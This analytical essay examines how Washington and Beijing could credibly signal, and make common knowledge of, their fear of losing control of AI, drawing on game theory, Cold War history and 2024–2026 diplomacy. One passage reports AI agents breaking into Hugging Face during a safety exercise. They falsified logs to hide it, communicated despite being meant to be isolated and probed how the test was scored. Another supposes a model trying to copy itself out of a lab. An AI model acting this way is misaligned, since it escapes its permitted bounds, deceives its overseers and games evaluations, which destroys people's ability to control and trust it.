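A frightened government can pause without proof that its rival will too, and the more frightened it is, the less confidence it needs. With C = 2, pausing is better than racing by 0.05 if the rival also pauses and worse by 0.19 if the rival races. The government should pause only if it is at least 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.05), or about 79%, sure that its rival will pause. With C = 5, as in the example of unequal fears, about 20% is enough.

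Suppose the government with C = 2 thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is afraid, and expects a frightened rival to pause. The rival then makes a solemn speech about the dangers of AI. If a rival that wasn't afraid would have made the same speech, the government still estimates a 50% chance that its rival is afraid, and races.

Suppose the rival does something that 80% of frightened governments would do but only 20% of others would. Out of 100 possible rivals, 50 are afraid, and 40 of those act. The other 50 are not afraid, and 10 of those act. Of the 50 that act, 40 are afraid, so the chance that the rival is afraid rises from 50% to 80%, which is just enough for a pause. If the rival had the opportunity to act and did nothing, the chance would fall to 20%.

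The margin is thin. If a frightened rival were only 90% likely to pause, because it had doubts of its own, the listener's confidence would be 72% and it would keep racing. The listener's initial suspicion also matters. If it started at 10%, the same act would raise the chance only to 31%. That would be enough for a government with C = 5, but one with C = 2 would need to see three independent acts of this kind.

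### Sunk costs, tied hands and reassurance

A costly signal is an act that a state would be unlikely to take if it didn't hold the belief it professes, because the act is expensive. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking.

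Suppose a government could persuade its rival to pause instead of race by doing something that lowers its own payoff. The rival's pause is worth 0.30 to a government with C = 1, which would then race alone, and 0.82 to a more frightened government with C = 5, which would pause too. An act that lowers the government's payoff by 0.4 is a good signal of fear, because only the more frightened government would still come out ahead. But the rival's pause is worth only about 0.38 to a government with C = 2, so that government would have to sacrifice between 0.30 and 0.38 to be believed. Slightly frightened governments therefore have little room to prove their fear, and even a sacrifice of 0.30 is almost a third of the difference between total defeat and safe victory.

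A government can give up much less by tying its hands, which here means accepting a penalty for cheating on a pause. Once its rival has paused, a government with C = 1 gains only 0.07 by racing, so a penalty of more than 0.07 would make it keep its word. It would accept the penalty because a mutual pause is worth more to it than a mutual race. The rival then can't tell whether the government is afraid, but it doesn't need to. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats commitments and costly signals as separate ways institutions might influence states, and this penalty works as a commitment. The penalty works only if the rival can detect cheating.

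Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost. Instalment costs are those a state must keep paying in future, and reducible costs are those it can partly recover, depending on what it does next. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds improved credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. For AI, equipment for monitoring data centres might be a reducible cost, because a government that buys it gets value from it only if it later accepts limits.

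Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Frightened governments meet this condition in the example. Suppose a government pauses first, hoping that a racing rival will follow. If the rival doesn't, a frightened government (C = 5) loses 0.11 and a less frightened one (C = 1) loses 0.22, because the frightened government values the extra safety more. The frightened government should take the risk if it sees at least an 11% chance that the rival will follow. The less frightened one needs about 49%, or 42% if it secretly plans to start racing again afterwards.

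*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies Kydd's theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who reassured the West at the end of the Cold War by making concessions. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles to America's 846 and let American inspectors watch. In 1988, Gorbachev announced a cut of half a million troops. A Soviet leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to make these concessions. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found that signals affected people in the direction it predicts.

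However, a government's words may still be some evidence of what it believes. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a state can reassure others by consistently claiming to be cooperative, because a hostile state making the same claim would have to hide whatever contradicts it. A government that claimed to be holding back out of fear of superintelligence while racing to build it would have to disguise enormous data centres and keep thousands of engineers quiet. It would be easier to say that AI was safe and build openly. But the argument doesn't apply to a government that makes no claim to be holding back, because it can say openly that AI is dangerous and that it intends to win the race.

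### The 2024 talks in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed to hold talks on the dangers of AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the South China Morning Post (2024), the American side had said beforehand that it would not discuss its policies for protecting technology, and it planned to complain about the security risks of China's use of AI.

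Four people who attended the US-China talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The two governments' public accounts, which PBS compared, also differed widely. Washington said it had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", while Beijing said it had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought Beijing was clearly referring to the chip controls. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, judged that the talks produced very limited consensus and no material outcome.

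Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for limits on a capability "as being a trap". He thinks the idea of losing control of AI sincerely seemed abstract to them, because they weren't trying to build AGI in the way American companies were. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claims. Two senior officials from the same administration disagree about whether the Chinese meant what they said, so an analyst who has only the official statements is unlikely to be able to tell.

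The choice of delegates may partly explain what happened. The Chinese co-chairman, Yang Tao, ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America. The American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls (Watson, 2024, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*). A diplomat in Yang's position would probably have raised the controls even if his colleagues were very worried about runaway AI. His delegation also included the Cyberspace Administration, which published its first warning about loss of control four months later. The talks are therefore only weak evidence that China wasn't afraid.

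In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The agreement was useful, but leaders with no fear of superintelligence would have agreed to it too, since few leaders want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### American warnings as Beijing hears them

American warnings about superintelligence usually reach Beijing along with restrictions on chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), says the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

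Export controls on chips are expensive for American chip companies, but that expense doesn't show that the government fears losing control of AI. A government with that fear would want to keep chips from a rival it thought careless, and a government that only wanted dominance would also want to keep chips from its rival. Even an expensive policy is evidence of fear only if a government faking that fear would not want to adopt it.

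When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, an editorial in the state-owned China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that the newspaper compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The same day, a Chinese standards body published its own warning about recursive self-improvement, so Beijing was objecting more to who was calling for a slowdown than to the concern behind it.

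A commentary by Li Yuhua, in Huxiu's *美国AI巨头集体呼吁放慢前沿模型能力 背后是资本、安全与竞争的三重博弈* (2026), calls the proposed slowdown a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in 206 BC at which the hosts plotted to kill their guest. Li argues that if a joint slowdown relied on model testing, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, American industry standards could become the international rules and limit China's ability to catch up. This is a serious difficulty because those same measures would let each side check the other's promises. Li also suggests selfish motives for the executives, such as OpenAI's need for some relief from the cost of the race.

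Other Chinese commentators distrust Americans whatever they say about slowing down AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who think that both the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop are trying to contain China. If readers take both positions as evidence of the same motive, neither position can change their minds.

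The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) points out that Washington has already used "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls, so Chinese officials fear that "AI safety" will become another excuse. The article recommends that each side try to learn what the other fears and is doing about it, and that they keep these talks separate from their economic disputes. Separating them seems sensible but hard, because access to chips is both an economic dispute and part of the danger.

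### Chinese appeals as Washington hears them

The Los Angeles Times describes a worry in Washington that China will plead weakness in AI talks to win concessions, as many Americans think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Representative Kat Cammack, a Republican, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*.

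In the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check whether it was keeping a promise. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said. If he is right about verification, tied hands would not work, because nobody would know when to impose the penalty for breaking a promise. Sunk costs could still work if the rival could see them.

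Some Chinese statements closely resemble the shared-fear argument. Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that Chinese experts say no "winner" can escape the risks of AI. Because the report comes from the Global Times, it is unlikely to persuade an American who already suspects a trick. Chinese denials don't persuade such people either. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that many Americans can't believe China isn't pursuing AGI, and wonder whether it has a secret project "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

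Chinese companies' actions are a better guide than newspaper articles to whether the government's stated fear is sincere. The Korea Times cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. Monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, which suggests growing interest among researchers but is weak evidence of what the government believes.

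*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the companies' behaviour. The companies are short of computing power and think runaway self-improvement is a long way off, so they see no reason to slow down and are trying to narrow the gap with American models. If this is right, the Chinese officials in Geneva may have been telling the truth when they called the danger theoretical, and the Americans who suspected them of hiding something may have overestimated them.

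### What a frightened state could do

| Act by a government | Would a government that wasn't afraid do it? | Has Washington or Beijing publicly done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop its companies' most advanced training for several months | Probably not, especially if it was ahead | No |
| Let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres | Probably not, if it planned to cheat | No |
| Limit recursive self-improvement by law, with heavy penalties | Perhaps, if it could ignore the law | No |
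| Tell its rival about its own serious AI accidents | Perhaps, if it could choose which ones | They announced a system in September 2026 |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | Yes | Yes, in 2024 |
| Restrict a rival's access to chips | Yes | Yes, Washington has since 2022 |

Neither government has clearly done anything that only fear would explain. The closest thing to a costly signal has come from companies. Amodei and Altman say their companies have slowed internal development, and Altman says this put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage (The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Beijing might reasonably conclude that people who have seen the most advanced models are worried. It can't conclude that Washington is worried, because the companies acted on their own. A reader who agrees with Li will also doubt Altman's claim and suspect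 that OpenAI welcomed the slowdown.

When a government doesn't take an easy step against a danger it says it fears, that can be evidence of how afraid it really is. American officials wanted at least one round of dedicated AI talks before the September summit. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that, after many delays, AI became one item in a meeting about trade. The summit produced a dialogue that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Free Press Journal reports that the officials in charge of the earlier talks, Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen that month. Almost any frightened government would find time for a meeting, so the delay suggests that at least one of the two governments isn't very frightened.

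In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. Without a text, voters and other governments can do little to hold the two leaders to the agreement, so it barely constrains them. Bessent, who announced the agreement, said in the same interview that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff.

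The value of a signal also depends on who sends it. If China promised not to start an intelligence recursion, Americans could reply that it lacked the chips to run one. The United States would give up more by making the same promise, so its promise would be more convincing but also less likely.

### The danger of looking afraid

A government that proves its fear may weaken its bargaining position. A rival can take its restraint for granted and also ask for something in return for cooperating, and the more frightened side will find it harder to refuse. If Washington convinced Beijing that it was terrified of losing control of AI, Beijing could agree to a joint slowdown only if it got access to chips.

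A government that fears losing control of AI has reason to hide its fear, because a rival could exploit it. Its silence therefore doesn't show that it is calm. If two rival governments both hide their fear, each will look unafraid to the other.

Some Chinese reactions to the American warnings look like the sprint that hawks in Washington expect. Eric Xu, the chairman of Huawei, said that Chinese laboratories couldn't yet perceive the risks that American ones were reporting and should build faster (Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*). In Hong Kong a few months later, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". But Gao also wanted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, and Xu's remark can be taken as an honest statement that China has not seen the evidence. Neither man was necessarily exploiting American fear. Still,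 an American official who had argued for slowing down would have trouble explaining these remarks to a sceptical president.

One way to limit the danger is to pause for a fixed period and extend it only if the rival responds. Gorbachev tried something like this in August 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called it propaganda and said that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests, so they gave up little by pausing. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, the Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The Soviet Union could safely go 18 months without testing because it already had tens of thousands of warheads, but a government that lost 18 months in a race to superintelligence might not get the chance to resume.

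## Turning private worry into common knowledge

Two governments can both be afraid of losing control of AI and still race, because each is unsure what the other will do. In the earlier example, a government with C = 2 should pause only if it is about 79% sure that its rival will pause too. The rival makes the same calculation, so Washington needs to know both whether Beijing is afraid and whether Beijing knows that Washington is.

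Suppose American spies obtain a secret memo showing that Chinese leaders are terrified of superintelligence, and Chinese spies obtain a similar American memo. Each government now knows that both are afraid, but neither knows that the other has found out. Washington thinks Beijing still believes the Americans are reckless, expects Beijing to race for that reason, and races itself. If each side then learned about the other's spying but not that its own had been noticed, the same problem would recur, because each would think the other still expected it to race. The problem disappears completely only when the fear is common knowledge, which means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

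### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) how much harm one missing confirmation can do. Two governments with C = 2 can take the place of his abstract players.

American scientists are about to find out whether superintelligence is dangerous, and the chances are even. If it is safe, Washington and Beijing each do better by racing, whatever the other does. If it is dangerous, both would like to pause together. Only Washington sees the result. If the result is that superintelligence is dangerous, Washington's computer automatically sends Beijing a message, Beijing's computer confirms it, Washington's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

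If Beijing receives nothing, it can be about 99% sure that there is no danger, so it races. Now suppose Washington has sent its first message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost or the confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 50.3%

Washington can therefore be at most 49.7% sure that Beijing will pause. It needs 79%, so it races.

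Beijing can work this out. If it has received the first message but no answer to its confirmation, there is a 50.3% chance that the confirmation got lost and that Washington is racing, so Beijing races too. The same reasoning applies after ten confirmations or a thousand. Both governments race even though each knows about the danger and knows that the other knows.

The result depends on how much confidence a government requires. One that requires less than 49.7% can pause as soon as it learns of the danger, without waiting for an answer, if it expects its rival to do the same. Under Roussel and colleagues' formula, this is possible when C is above about 2.9, though neither they nor Rubinstein make this calculation. Layers of knowledge therefore matter most for moderately frightened governments, since very frightened ones can manage with fewer.

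Real people are unlikely to reason through a thousand steps. Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that a player who saw the number 17 on the screen would still refuse to act. The players in his game also can't choose when to stop confirming. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson later showed that players who decide whether to send each message can coordinate after just a few. But officials do worry about the first few steps, and they are usually unsure about more than whether an email arrived.

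### Saying it in the same room

The standard reply to Rubinstein's puzzle is to avoid the chain of messages. If Xi tells Trump across a table that he fears losing control of AI, both men hear it and each can see that the other has heard. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies are likewise useful because everyone in the crowd can see everyone else watching.

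Some experimental evidence supports this. Kyle Thomas and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between working alone for a safe profit and trying to work with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner tried too. People were much more willing to try when a loudspeaker had announced the opportunity to both of them than when they knew only that their partner had heard about it.

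A meeting makes what the leaders say common knowledge, but it can't make it common knowledge that they believe it. If Xi says he fears losing control of AI and Trump suspects he is bluffing, the statement doesn't help much. The two leaders also have to tell other people what they heard, and an official who wasn't in the room may get a different account.

Hendrycks and colleagues also base MAIM on common knowledge, but of each side's readiness to sabotage rather than its fear. This is meant to keep anyone from misreading an attack and escalating needlessly. Readiness is easier to establish than fear, because a government can announce a threat publicly and, if necessary, demonstrate it by sabotaging one data centre. It has no comparable way to show that it is frightened, except perhaps by giving up something valuable.

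### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cool continents below freezing. They called this nuclear winter. It resembles loss of control over AI because an attacker could ruin its own harvests even if the enemy never fired back.

The scientists made unusual efforts to share the nuclear winter finding before their paper appeared. They presented it at a public conference in Washington and discussed it by satellite link with Soviet scientists in Moscow, who had made similar calculations. Both governments therefore knew about the theory and knew that the other did too. But American intelligence analysts reported in 1984 that the Soviet work relied heavily on American models and that Moscow was using the theory as propaganda. The analysts therefore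 had little reason to treat Soviet agreement as independent evidence or as proof of Soviet fear.

The evidence that nuclear winter changed policy is mixed. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about it had been "a great stimulus" to act. Reagan mentioned it in a 1985 interview, comparing it to the cold summers that had followed volcanic eruptions. But in March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the theory was uncertain and did not require a change of strategy. The Pentagon thought that, if anything, it strengthened the case for missile defence. By 1986 other scientists were predicting much milder cooling.

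Both leaders had other reasons to want fewer weapons, and Gorbachev was recalling events long afterward. The prospect of nuclear winter probably helped people who already favoured cuts to argue for them, but it is hard to find a decision it caused.

### What the 1985 statement achieved

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ozimek (2026) recalls in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that Reagan had used the same words in his 1984 State of the Union address. The two leaders also said they would not seek military superiority.

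Most people already believed that a nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone, but each government had reason to wonder whether the other did. American planning documents from the early 1980s had referred to "prevailing" in a nuclear war, and some Americans read Soviet doctrine the same way. A joint statement made it harder for either government to talk like that again, and each could quote it at the other.

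The statement didn't reduce any arsenals. The Reykjavik talks broke down over missile defence 11 months later, and the superpowers did not agree to destroy missiles until 1987, after Gorbachev had dropped his demand for limits on Reagan's programme. He might have dropped it without the statement. The best argument for the statement is that it made later concessions easier to defend at home, but this is difficult to test.

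Later uses of the sentence are less encouraging. The five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin put his nuclear forces on alert. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin repeated it in Shenzhen, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply. Croucher dismisses the sentence as a recycled vow in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February, and the Pentagon expected China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

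So three governments can share a belief, sign a statement of it and know that the others have signed too, while their arsenals grow. The statement may still discourage a leader from thinking that a nuclear war could be won. But a similar statement about superintelligence would not by itself stop anyone from building it.

### From Mythos to Shenzhen

The 2024 talks in Geneva led to no second round, and Washington and Beijing began 2026 without a regular conversation about AI. In the spring Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing. Jake Sullivan, who had urged Trump's team to continue the talks and found little interest, said this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

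Officials were mostly alarmed that people could use Mythos as a cyberweapon to break into banks, hospitals and government databases. A government could fear this without expecting Mythos to escape anyone's control. The discussions were also private, and in April the White House had accused Chinese groups of copying American models on an "industrial scale". Beijing could easily have concluded that Washington was worried about Chinese hackers.

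The break-in at Hugging Face in July was more public and more relevant. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

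Nobody had ordered the attack on Hugging Face, so it was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, though people could still stop the agents. Newspapers around the world covered it, so each government must have known that the other had heard about it. But the two governments had no joint account of what it meant, and an official who wanted to could dismiss it as hacking.

Two months later the leaders met in Washington. According to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the American side had proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. China's Commerce Ministry announced that officials had held a first AI dialogue during trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). After the summit both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a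 channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet described both measures in almost the same words, as a way to exchange views on "risks and benefits".

This was a public event, since each side announced it and could read the other's announcement, but it created very little common knowledge. The fact sheet doesn't explain what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two governments also described different goals for the dialogue. China's Foreign Ministry called it an "important pathway" for global governance and wanted a central role for the United Nations. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to addressing loss of control when he suggested that later talks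 could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Some Chinese analysts saw the lack of definitions as the next problem to solve. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the state security ministry, called for shared terms for AI risks. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, asked in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* what kinds of model behaviour should count as a serious loss of control. It quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that the two sides had left specific questions for November because time had been very short in September.

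The two governments publicised different things about the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's wish to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese account added that Trump had named super intelligence as a field for cooperation. Neither account included the understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced the next day. So although both leaders were in the room, an outsider can't tell from the two accounts whether they would describe their agreement in the same way. The leaders put their sentence about nuclear war in writing that same day. Ta Nea's *Διπλωματία* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, includes all four points of that declaration, and none is about AI.

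Trump also said publicly after the meeting that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", then added, "But whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). Beijing heard both remarks, and Washington knows that it did. A public statement can turn a leader's desire to win into common knowledge as easily as it can a leader's fear.

The next round of the dialogue had not yet taken place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had scheduled it for 27 November and were preparing for it through their trade talks. Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

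| Event in 2026 | Did both sides know that both knew? | Was it about losing control? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm over Mythos | They knew about the model, but discussed their alarm privately | Mostly not, since officials feared hacking |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Yes, on a small scale |
| September dialogue and channel | Yes | Possibly, depending on what counts as an incident |
| Xi's remark on human control | Yes, and China published it | Yes, in general terms |
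| Understanding on military decisions | The leaders did, but only Washington announced it | No, it was about what people delegate to machines |

Only the Hugging Face break-in and Xi's remark clearly meet both conditions. The break-in was an accident that nobody had agreed how to interpret, and Xi's remark was a single sentence that the other leader did not publicly repeat.

### What an accident teaches

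A public accident can make distrust, rather than fear, common knowledge. A Chinese official who reads about the Hugging Face incident might conclude that nobody can reliably control such agents, or only that American companies are careless, which would be a reason for China to get ahead of them. Americans could draw the same lesson from a Chinese accident.

Extending Roussel and colleagues' formula shows how much this matters. Suppose two equal rivals with C = 5 at first think racing carries a 15% risk for either of them. An accident then makes one government raise its estimate to 30%, either for its rival only or for both, while racing remains as fast as before.

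| What the government concludes | Risk if it races | Risk if its rival races | How sure it must be that the rival will pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| The rival is careless | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Nobody can control these systems well | 30% | 30% | It pauses in any case |

If the government blames its rival for the accident, it needs more than twice as much confidence before it will pause, but if it blames the technology for the same accident, it pauses even when it expects the rival to race. The explanation the two governments settle on may therefore matter more than the damage.

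An accident could also look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. The July break-in shows how hard this could be. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent those four days preparing to retaliate, and Washington could not have told Beijing whose agents were responsible because OpenAI didn't know yet.

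### How the two governments could go further

The incident channel is the most developed tool, and its value depends on what the governments agree to report. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger for a report was an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command.

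A channel limited to serious harm would help prevent a war but would do less to build shared fear. The most informative event might be one that hurt nobody, such as a model trying to copy itself out of a laboratory and nearly succeeding. A rule about national security threats would not require either government to report this, and both would be embarrassed to. Yuyuan Tantian wants the rules to cover escapes of this kind, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report. It argues that without reports, there are no cases to learn from.

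Rubinstein's game illustrates why a telephone or video line is better than an exchange of documents. Who answers also matters, because if a technical official in Beijing learns about an American accident and the Politburo doesn't, the two governments have no common knowledge of it. Publishing the reports would solve this but would discourage honest reporting, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

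Joint tests would probably be more convincing to each side than reports. A good precedent is the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to check whether their instruments could verify a treaty. Two delegations could similarly watch the same AI model try to evade the same restrictions. Neither would have to trust the other's account, and it would be harder to blame the result on the other side's carelessness. Bessent, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), expects the two countries to exchange practices, which is more modest because each would still run its own tests.

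The main obstacle is again that such a test reveals capabilities as well as dangers. The delegations could avoid this by testing a model that anyone can download, since neither would reveal any secrets. Such models are usually weaker than the best secret ones, so a sceptic could say the test proved little about superintelligence. The test could still settle some disagreements about how often today's systems break out.

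Scientists can meet even when their governments won't. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which is close to a ban on unsupervised recursive self-improvement. But as with nuclear winter, each leader can know what the scientists think without knowing whether the other leader agrees. These meetings are most useful if the scientists report to their governments afterwards and each government knows that the other's scientists do the same.

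A joint statement by the leaders is the fastest way to create common knowledge, but it is easily wasted. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could adapt the 1985 sentence and declare that nobody can win a race to a superintelligence that nobody controls, but either leader could say this without meaning it. In a more useful statement, both leaders would name an act, such as starting an intelligence recursion without human supervision, and say that they would regard it as a danger to their own country, whoever did it. A government that privately planned a recursion might refuse to sign, which would give the other side a reason to ask why.
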